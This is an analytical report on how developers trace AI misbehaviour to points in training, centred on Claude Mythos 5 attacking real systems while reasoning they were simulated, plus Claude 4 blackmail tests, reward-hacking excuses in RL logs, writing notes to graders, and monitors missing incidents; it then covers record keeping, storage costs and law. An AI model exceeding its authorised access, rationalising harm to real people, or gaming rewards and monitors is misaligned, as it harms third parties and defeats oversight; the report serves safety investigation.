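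Two other results suggest that the habit came from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI, then lightly fine-tuned them on chat transcripts. The blackmail rate was 19 percent with these documents and 65 percent without them.

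The 65 percent may be more informative than the improvement, because that model blackmailed most of the time without having been through RL. RL could still have contributed, since some of the chat transcripts came from Anthropic's production RL and could have passed on habits learned there.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the gap most directly, by changing only the safety training. They took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 and ran RL on harmful chat requests, with and without tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, but with these additions its behavior improved slightly faster in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. The effect may have been small because the gap was only part of the cause, or because merely describing tools did little to fill it.

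Later Claude models improved much more. Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of trials, while every model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same test. The drop doesn't prove what originally caused the blackmail, because good safety training could suppress it whether it came from pretraining or from a bad reward. Training for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also included scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

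Elimination also works only if the list of explanations is complete and only one of them is true. The blackmail could have required both pretraining that supplied the idea and RL on other tasks that made the model more persistent in pursuing its goals. Forks of the original Claude 4 run, with and without each suspected part, could have tested this. Similarly, Anthropic found no definitive root cause for biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, even though adding alignment environments to RL reduced it.

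## A worked case: biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfigured test environment had let Claude Mythos 5 reach the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise, although the model had been told it had no internet access. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside computers installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database. In its reasoning, it mostly described all of this as happening in a simulation.

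Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read evidence selectively to justify continuing its task. To find the origin of this behavior, Anthropic tested older models and saved checkpoints, searched its RL logs and compared two forks of the training run. It found no single root cause. It also concluded that RL doesn't appear to have encouraged the behavior, though the evidence for that is weaker.

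### Showing that the reasoning was biased

In July, Anthropic said that the model attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later judged that claim too strong because it rested on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

For a better test, Anthropic showed each output the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of cases, called it simulated in 72 percent, and ignored the question in the rest. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

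Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live public system stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

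So at least two tendencies needed explaining. One was biased reasoning, and the other was what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. They could have different histories, and Anthropic searched the model's training mainly for the origin of the biased reasoning.

### Tests on older models and RL checkpoints

Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tempted a model to explain away either a sign that its target was real or a rule. It ran each scenario five times per model, and a grader model scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The tests covered production models going back to Claude 4.

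Most of the older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The habit is therefore at least as old as the Claude 4 models, and Mythos 5 had a fairly ordinary amount of it by this measure. The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic concludes that its training has progressively reduced the behavior. That is broadly right, but Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 2.4.

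Mythos 5 stood out much more in a simulated version of the exercise, where it took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for the next worst model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had one of the highest scores for biased reasoning but took a severely harmful action in only 21 percent of runs. Even a complete explanation of biased reasoning would therefore leave much of the incident unexplained.

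The scores are also less precise than 60 runs per model would suggest, because the five runs of each scenario tend to be similar. Anthropic designed the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other production models, so a model that wasn't used in the design could look better by comparison.

Anthropic also ran the scenarios on checkpoints from early, middle and late RL for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5's average fell from 4.4 to 1.9 and then to 1.7, so most of its improvement came in the first half of RL. Mythos 5.1 started at 1.9 and fell only to 1.6. Most of the change that made Mythos 5.1 less biased than its predecessors therefore happened before the first of these checkpoints, either in an earlier training phase or near the start of RL.

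For Mythos 5 itself, Anthropic published scores for only two points in training. A checkpoint from midway through RL averaged 5.2, and the released model averaged 4.1. The biased reasoning was therefore already present midway through RL and became somewhat milder afterward. These scores don't show whether it was present when RL began.

### Flagged rollouts in the RL logs

The logs also cover earlier parts of training. Anthropic used a classifier to flag rollouts in which the model recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The classifier flagged 3.4 percent of rollouts early in Mythos 5's RL, 1.7 percent in the middle and 2.0 percent late. The table compares these rates with the average test scores, using the released model's score where Anthropic gave no separate figure for late RL.

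| Model | Flagged rollouts: early, middle, late RL | Test score: early, middle, late RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1%, 3.0%, 2.1% | –, –, 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4%, 1.7%, 2.0% | –, 5.2, 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7%, 2.5%, 2.7% | 4.4, 1.9, 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5%, 2.4%, 2.5% | 1.9, 1.6, 1.6 |

The two measures don't rise and fall together. Opus 5's test score fell by more than half while its rate in the logs barely changed. Late in training, Mythos 5 had the lowest log rate of the four models and the highest test score. Comparing log rates between models is risky because each trained on a different mix of tasks, so the mismatch within Opus 5's run is stronger evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear how closely the behavior in the logs relates to the severe form in the incident.

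One reason is that the logs mostly contain other excuses. In 42.1 percent of Mythos 5's flagged rollouts, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In 18.6 percent, it invented a reason to give up, and in 15.5 percent it guessed what the answer key would contain. The excuse from the incident, that none of this was real, appeared in only 0.5 percent.

The overall rate is therefore almost useless for tracking that excuse. If 2 percent of rollouts are flagged and 0.5 percent of those contain the excuse, it appears in about one rollout in 10,000. Even if it became ten times as common, the overall rate would rise only from 2.0 to about 2.1 percent.

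### The "only simulated" excuse

Anthropic therefore searched separately for rollouts in which the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. About 0.025 percent of all Mythos 5 RL rollouts fit this description, mostly in tasks where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model then tried alternatives such as making up data or bypassing warnings. In one rollout, it bought a ticket with a coworker's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

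In certain computer and website tasks, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in Mythos 5's RL to 0.14 percent late in RL. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an anomaly in how often it used this excuse for destructive actions, but the published figures for the other models all come from late in RL, so there is no early figure to compare with the 0.65 percent. Late in RL, Mythos 5's rate was less than twice that of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, and lower than Opus 5's 0.21 percent. Mythos 5 may have been unusual only early in training, or the other models may have had a similar early peak.

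In these training tasks, the excuse was correct, because the websites and applications were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulated environments may have biased its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model could learn that assumption from thousands of harmless rollouts in which it never made an excuse, so a search for bad behavior would miss most of the training that produced the assumption.

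The other incidents fit this only partly. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January 2026, in an incident that Anthropic's first search missed. None of its reasoning described the environment as simulated, but it usually assumed that the systems were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. The habit of finding a reason to continue may therefore be older than the excuse that the environment is simulated, though the three situations were too different to date either one.

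### Why a falling rate doesn't clear RL

The rates of biased reasoning in the logs didn't rise, so Anthropic argues that RL wasn't obviously or consistently encouraging it. Biased reasoning was rare, and it should have become more common if reward had been the main influence on it and nothing else had changed. But several other things could have kept the rate down.

The model may have had fewer opportunities to make excuses. A model usually needs an excuse only when something prevents it from doing the task honestly. Suppose 17 percent of early rollouts contain such an obstacle, and the model makes an excuse to get past it in 20 percent of those. The logged rate would be 3.4 percent. If the model gets better at the tasks and engineers repair some of the broken ones, the share of rollouts with an obstacle might fall to 5 percent. Even if the model then made excuses in 40 percent of those,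 twice as often as before, the logged rate would fall to 2.0 percent.

These figures are invented, but the conditions are realistic. Models generally solve more of their tasks as RL proceeds. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments where it saw the excuses, though it doesn't say how many it changed during Mythos 5's training. Engineers could check by tracking a fixed set of tasks through the run and counting only the rollouts in which the honest route was blocked.

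Other training could also have hidden the effect of a bad reward. If flawed computer-use tasks encouraged excuses while other tasks penalized them, the overall rate could fall even while the flawed tasks pushed it up. Or the model could have come out of an earlier phase already making excuses often, and occasional rewards could have kept the habit from fading completely.

The classifier flags a rollout only if the model's writing shows that it recognizes a constraint, so a model that stopped mentioning constraints but still broke them would seem to improve.

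A more direct test would compare the rewards of rollouts with and without an excuse on the same task. When a task has no legitimate solution, a model may earn full reward by rationalizing a forbidden shortcut and nothing by stopping honestly. Anthropic published rates of biased reasoning but not this comparison. If rollouts with excuses earned no more than honest attempts, that would support Anthropic's conclusion far better than a falling rate does.

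Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior, and that such defects may have played a part in the incidents. Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors, which left flawed environments in training for longer. These findings make it harder to rule out RL as a source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though they don't show that these environments caused it.

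### The version Anthropic chose

While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of a few environments meant to teach a model when to stop. In one type, engineers took an ordinary task and made it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earned reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Staff weren't sure the environments were good enough. They had little evidence that the environments would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

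Anthropic trained one version of the model with these environments and a second without them. The second version's rewards also penalized the model for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but it scored about as well as Mythos Preview, and the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

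Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake made with imperfect information. After follow-up experiments, it no longer thinks the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it thinks removing them probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with more recent models.

The comparison with Mythos Preview was reassuring only because nobody was measuring biased reasoning when Anthropic made its choice. On the later test of biased reasoning, Mythos Preview averaged 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. A habit can get much worse while an overall alignment score hardly changes.

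Some of the harm could also have come from the new penalty. A model that loses reward for asking unnecessary questions may become less willing to ask necessary ones, such as whether a system is within the scope of its task. Version two included both changes, so comparing it with version one can't show how much each contributed.

### What the fork shows

The best evidence that alignment environments would have helped comes from two continuations of a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's RL. Anthropic scored the checkpoint and both continuations on the 12 scenarios.

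| Model | Mean severity | Median severity |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through RL | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Continuation with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The score fell by 1.1 points during the rest of Mythos 5's actual training and by 2.4 points in the continuation with more alignment environments. The extra environments therefore seem to have reduced it by a further 1.3 points. Comparing that continuation only with the starting checkpoint would have attributed all 2.4 points to them.

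Anthropic calls the improvement over the released model significant. But it seems to have trained each continuation only once, so some of the difference could be chance, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The 12 "seeds" it mentions are starting points for the test scenarios, not repeated training runs. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the better continuation was the rejected version one or a later experiment. If it was version one, the penalty for asking questions could again explain the difference.

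As with blackmail in Claude 4, even a perfectly measured improvement wouldn't show where the habit came from. Both continuations also share the first half of RL, so comparing them can't show whether that half made the habit better or worse.

Rerunning RL from a checkpoint saved before it began, with the flawed computer-use tasks removed or their rewards corrected, would test the suspected cause directly. If the severity at mid-RL fell well below 5.2, those tasks would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed about the same, Anthropic's doubts about RL would have much stronger support, at least for those tasks.

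### What a checkpoint from before RL would add

Running the 12 scenarios on the last checkpoint before RL would take much less compute. Anthropic's published results don't include that checkpoint. If it scored around 5, most of the habit would predate RL, and the search would move to pretraining, midtraining and SFT. If it scored close to 1, the habit would have grown during the first half of RL, even though the rate of flagged rollouts fell in that period.

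The same test on Mythos 5.1 would help explain its low score early in RL. If its checkpoint from before RL also scored low, engineers could look for differences between the two models' earlier training data. If that checkpoint scored high, something at the start of RL must have lowered the score, and engineers could check which tasks the model practiced first.

A model that hasn't been through RL may be too weak for long cybersecurity tasks, though, and could get a good score just because it never reaches the point where it needs an excuse. Engineers could avoid this by giving every checkpoint the same partial transcript and asking about each new piece of evidence, then asking about the same evidence without the transcript. A simple measure of bias would be

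bias = (share judged real on its own) − (share judged real within the task)

A weak checkpoint that can't recognize a real system would score low on both terms, so its poor judgment wouldn't be mistaken for bias. Mythos 5 scored 79 and 1 percent in the incident, a gap of 78 points. This gap overstates what the new test would find, because nobody asked the model about each piece of evidence during the incident. The transcript would also have to come from a single model, and a checkpoint might judge another model's work more fairly than its own.

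Even a clear result would only narrow down the possible causes. Biased reasoning appeared in every generation since Claude 4, so the models may have learned it from similar pretraining text, from examples written by earlier Claude models, or from flawed RL tasks that recurred across generations. Telling these causes apart would require provenance records as well as checkpoints.

### What Anthropic concluded, and what came later

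Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand what caused biased reasoning or why it was so severe in Mythos 5. Its leading explanation is that later models improved because of better RL tasks and more alignment training. Anthropic had described milder cases in earlier system cards, including one in which Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing after calling it unethical. But until this investigation, the company hadn't tracked the behavior closely or measured it across training runs, so it had to reconstruct the behavior's history.

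Anthropic had acted much faster on habits it noticed during training. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, staff saw Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of RL, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

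On October 23, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published studies of a separate incident in the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same pattern of reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the person Mythos 5 was targeting was real, and all 15 favored the person being simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, at least a few should have favored the person being real.

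They also found that Mythos 5 often continued an attack in situations where it said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm real people. Five of the six other models they tested did this too. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this, because doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also think that Opus 5.5's better behavior may partly reflect its greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which is a reason for caution about the improvement in Anthropic's newer models generally.

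An outside investigation might settle some of these questions. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to examine the four incidents Anthropic had found. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. In October, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review is based solely on the company's August risk report, so it can't confirm or correct Anthropic's account of where the biased reasoning came from.

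## Which records would have to be kept

Anthropic was able to trace biased reasoning across several generations of Claude because it still had the older models, some RL checkpoints and the logs. A developer can't recreate most of these records later, because a second training run would produce different rollouts and perhaps a model that behaves differently. Developers therefore have to choose what to keep before they know which misbehavior they will need to explain.

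### What each method needs

Each way of dating a misbehavior, or of finding its cause, depends on particular records.

| Record | What to save | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at phase boundaries | Weights at the end of each phase, and before and after any merge | In which phase did the behavior first appear? |
| Checkpoints within RL | Weights at regular intervals | When did the rate rise, and did it fall again before release? |
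| Full training state | Optimizer state, data order, random seeds, software and hardware settings | Would the behavior have developed with other data or another reward? |
| Rollouts | Reasoning, actions, results, each part of the reward, and the exact text that each grader received | Did training reward the behavior? |
| Environments and reward code | Every version, with the dates of its use | Was there a loophole, and when did the model first train on it? |
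| Classifiers | Instructions, underlying model, dates and verdicts, including flags that reviewers dismissed | Did the behavior change, or only its detection? |
| Evaluation outputs | Full outputs, prompts, sampling settings and judge version | Are an old score and a new one comparable? |
| Data lineage | The model version, prompt and filter behind each generated example | Did the habit come from an earlier model? |
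| Run history | Rollbacks, discarded branches, forks and side versions | Which checkpoints led to the released model? |

Engineers can reconstruct some of these records from others. They can recover lost scores by testing the checkpoint again, but they can't rebuild a missing checkpoint from its scores. The original rollouts and the data lineage have no substitute. A developer that can keep only a few records should start with those two and a checkpoint from the end of each phase.

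Only forks require the full training state. Engineers who restore the weights without the optimizer's running averages, for example, start a slightly different run. The records should also include the hardware settings, because Feng and colleagues found that just splitting batches differently could greatly change a model's final behavior.

Developers should archive each training environment before repairing it, because a fork that tests whether a broken environment caused a habit needs the broken version. Faulty environments are easy to lose because developers have good reason to fix them. When Anthropic froze its production RL environments in April 2026, it required staff to have every repaired environment recertified before another training run could use it, which should help the next model.

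Developers would also have to keep records of training they throw away. Mythos Preview began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during the three days of RL that Anthropic dropped from its run. A company that saved only the checkpoints leading to its released model would have deleted the best evidence of how the habit formed.

Data lineage records should name the exact model version that wrote each synthetic example. A note that a dataset contains "synthetic data from other models" would not have helped Blank and colleagues, who traced capitulation in Olmo 3 to the particular pair of models that wrote the better and worse answers. The exact version also matters because a habit can pass from one generation of models to the next through such data, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models may have done.

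### How much storage this takes

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

Training software typically also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight and two 32-bit running averages. These add 12 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint with its full training state takes up

10¹² × (2 + 12) bytes = 14 TB

| Plan for 100 checkpoints | Storage |
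|---|---|
| Weights only | 200 TB |
| Weights every time, full state every tenth time | 320 TB |
| Full state every time | 1,400 TB, or 1.4 petabytes |

The middle plan gives an investigator most of what the largest one does. Retesting and model diffing use only the weights, so 100 evenly spaced copies can narrow an onset to about 1 percent of the run. Forks need the full state, but they don't have to start at the onset. In an RL run of 1,000 steps, the developer would save weights every 10 steps and the full state every 100. If the misbehavior appeared between steps 430 and 440, engineers could restore step 400 and train from there. They would repeat only 30 steps that the largest plan would let them skip, in exchange for cutting storage by more than three-quarters.

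Behavior often changes fastest just after the data changes. Huang and Cai found that sycophancy in Olmo 3 rose within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. Instead of spacing checkpoints evenly, a developer could save weights more often after each phase boundary and whenever engineers add a large group of new environments. It should also save the full training state at every boundary, since testing a reward that was bad from the first day of RL requires restarting from before RL.

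This plan would not keep the records needed for Zhang and colleagues' method of estimating a training phase's effect. The method uses records of every step, and for a run of 1,000 steps these records would take up several petabytes.

Text takes much less space than checkpoints. Suppose the same RL run generates 2,000 rollouts per step, each containing 50,000 tokens at about 4 bytes per token. The run's 2 million rollouts would take up about 400 gigabytes, a fifth of a single weights-only checkpoint. Screenshots from computer-use tasks and copies of the environments' disks could add far more, but the reasoning, actions and rewards take up so little space that developers have little excuse for saving only the rollouts that a classifier flagged.

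Storing checkpoints costs less than their size suggests. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the middle plan would cost about $384,000 over five years, and saving the full state every time would cost about $1.7 million. A developer that can train a trillion-parameter model can afford either for one run. The difference between the plans matters more for a company that does many runs. Ten runs a year, with a backup of everything, would add 6.4 petabytes a year under the middle plan and 28 petabytes a year if the full state were saved every time.

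### Records that existed but went unnoticed

A record is useful only if people can find it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, and the set included the incident from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

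Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including RL environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents (helper models that another model directs). The original search had covered about 0.03 percent of that number. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

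Nothing had been deleted, but Anthropic seems to have lacked a reliable catalog of which evaluations had run, on which model and in what environment. Even a careful catalog could have been wrong if it recorded only the intended settings, since all four prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. A useful catalog would record the network connections each environment actually made.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows why a monitor's verdict can't replace the transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's environment as simulated. A company that kept only the transcripts these monitors flagged would therefore have lost this one.

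The other failure was the accidental exposure of models' reasoning to graders. Anthropic traced it to several misconfigurations in the code that runs its production environments, which it rebuilt during the April freeze with new technical protections.

The list of affected models grew over time. Comments on Redwood Research's post about the errors quote several of Anthropic's disclosures. In one, Anthropic says the error affecting about 8 percent of RL episodes was confined to computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In others, it adds Opus 4.7, with 7.8 percent of episodes affected, and Opus 4.8, with far fewer. A separate, earlier error had also affected Opus 4.6, in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training.

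An investigator who wants to date a change in a model's reasoning has to know which rollouts the error affected, since a drop in suspicious reasoning on affected office tasks means less than the same drop on unaffected coding tasks. Redwood Research points out that a later model trained on an affected model's reasoning might partly inherit the habit of hiding its reasoning.

Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of the exact text sent to the graders would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 percent of samples contain the model's reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

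1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98 percent

For an error that affects 0.01 percent of samples, the chance is only about 1 percent. Redwood Research also suggests an automated test that could cover far more rollouts. Engineers would change only the reasoning in a rollout and score it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader is using the reasoning.

This test could also settle a disagreement in the comments. One reader argued that the exposure was probably harmless because the graders for such tasks only had to check whether the model had finished the job. A reply countered that a grading model might well penalize a stated intention to cheat, even if nobody had asked it to. Engineers could run the test years later if they still had the old rollouts, grader inputs and reward code.

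### What the law requires

Ciaperoni and colleagues want every claim about why a model's behavior changed to be traceable to particular datasets, prompts and training settings. They also argue that rules in the EU, US states and China already require developers to document the causal chain behind major changes. The main EU and US provisions for the largest models are weaker. These provisions require developers to describe a model's training and report serious incidents, and their retention rules don't mention checkpoints or RL logs.

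| Rule | What developers must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | A description of training, data and evaluations | The annex sets no period |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | At least 10 years after release |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after release |
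| EU code, safety and security chapter | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted information from published documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Unredacted information from published documents | 5 years |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must prepare. It covers the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and the type and origin of the data. For models that pose a "systemic risk", which generally means the most capable ones, it also covers evaluation results and, where applicable, adversarial testing and fine-tuning for alignment. A developer could meet these requirements by describing its reward functions well, even if it then deleted the code for them.

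Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to fill in a standard form about each model and keep old versions of the form for at least ten years after the model's release. An investigator could use those versions to see when the developer's description of its training changed.

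The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to models with systemic risk, comes closer to what an investigator needs. Its preamble says that information about the origins of an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it, so companies need to document relevant information in advance. Signatories also agree to run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by training compute or stage of development, and to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results. This could produce a dated evaluation history that starts during training. However, it would mostly cover severe risks, and investigators couldn't rescore the original outputs with a new judge if they had only descriptions of the results.

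After a serious incident, signatories must report the chain of events and provide a root cause analysis. The analysis must cover the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. Training history would be a natural factor to include, but the code doesn't name it. A company could attribute an incident entirely to the prompt and a misconfigured sandbox without investigating where the model's behavior came from.

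The deadlines may also push companies toward simple explanations. A first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and doesn't need the root cause analysis. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. Running a full set of forks can take months, so a company using them would need more machines, a smaller experiment or a later update to its report.

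#### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If a developer redacts something from these documents, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty covers only what the developer wrote in the documents, so a developer that didn't discuss its RL logs there doesn't have to keep anything about them under this rule.

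Developers in California must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An incident generally qualifies only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the misbehavior that developers have tried to trace to a point in training, such as special-casing and sycophancy, would not qualify.

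The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same five-year rule for redacted information and a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

An earlier version of the New York bill would have been more useful to investigators. The New York State Senate's text required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither requirement is in the final law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the governor and the bill's sponsor agreed to replace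 much of the text with provisions similar to California's. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require a yearly outside report on how well developers follow their own safety frameworks. The report could reveal a failure to keep logs only if the developer had promised to keep them.

### Objections and outside access

The most serious objection to keeping a large archive is that someone could steal the checkpoints. Each one is a working copy of a model, and some of the most dangerous may be copies the developer never intended to release, such as versions from before safety training. Anthropic describes the theft of weights as a growing risk and worries about its own models breaking out of its systems. In 2026 it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and blocked outgoing network traffic from its computing clusters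 by default.

Archived checkpoints can be secured more strictly than deployed models because they don't have to serve users. A developer can encrypt them, keep them disconnected from any network, and require two people to approve each use. Investigators can run their tests where the weights are stored and take away only the results. Some security risk remains, especially from insiders, which is a good reason not to save more copies than an investigation is likely to need.

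Privacy is mostly a problem for records from users. Tasks written for RL may contain little personal information, but preference ratings and conversations collected for training can contain a lot. Developers can store these separately, remove names and delete them sooner. If they delete a conversation that the model trained on, they can no longer rerun that part of training exactly. They should record what they deleted and when, so that an investigator who reruns training from a checkpoint knows how the new run differs from the original.

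Different records also need different retention periods. The earlier New York bill would have required test records to be kept for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. That rule would suit phase-boundary checkpoints and data lineage better than a fixed term. The period should probably also cover any later model trained on the first one's outputs, since the later model can pick up the same misbehavior.

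A developer could delete most of the closely spaced RL checkpoints sooner. Keeping only every fifth one after two years would shrink 200 TB of weights to 40 TB, but the shortest possible onset interval would grow from 1 to 5 percent of the run. Before deleting the rest, engineers could run a broad set of prompts on each checkpoint and save the answers. Those answers would help only with misbehavior that the prompts happened to bring out, so deleting the checkpoints would still lose some evidence.

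Trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees the records, but not a strong reason to destroy them. Anthropic's agreement with METR already gives an outsider access to confidential records. Anthropic says it will allow as much time as METR considers necessary, though both sides must agree to any extension. The arrangement helped even before METR published anything, because preparing the files for METR exposed the gap in Anthropic's own search.

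The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation from the developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how. The Commission can request access to weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts a model, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also appoint independent experts, who must commit to confidentiality and maintain security procedures. When judging their independence, it considers any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

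Some in the industry objected to the breadth of this access. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticized the phrase about employees' access because it would set a different standard for each company. The Commission kept the phrase. The criticism has some merit for investigations of past training, because a company that gives few employees access to old checkpoints could argue that regulators should get no more access than those employees. But the regulation says that access isn't limited to what employees have.

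The regulation's larger weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to keep checkpoints or logs. It also doesn't specify whether access to the model under evaluation includes earlier checkpoints from the same run. The Commission has five years after a violation to impose a fine. Investigative steps can restart that period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case can suspend it, which extends the limit further. A developer could have deleted most of the evidence about a model's training long before the time runs out.

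Companies may also hesitate to keep records that could be used against them. The EU code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. These protections apply to the reports and don't rule out a court demand for the underlying logs, so some developers may still see an advantage in deleting them.

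### Checking that nobody changed a record

An outsider who receives an old checkpoint or log needs some assurance that it is the original, which a cryptographic hash can provide. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number (always 256 bits for the common SHA-256 function) that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a 2 TB checkpoint would almost certainly produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

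In the invented case, the company could send METR the hash of its April 9 checkpoint that same day. If METR received the checkpoint during an investigation in June, it could compute the hash again and check that it matched the one sent in April. METR would not need to store the weights before then, and the hash alone would reveal almost nothing about them.

For a log, the developer can link the hashes into a chain. If H is the hash function, then the hash for entry i is

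hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The developer signs the latest hash with a secret key and sends it to an outsider every day. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the developer can't later deny having sent that hash. If the developer held the only copy of the hashes, it could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

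Developers can still correct mistakes in such a log by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. Anthropic's revision of Opus 4's hacking rate, for example, would appear as a dated correction.

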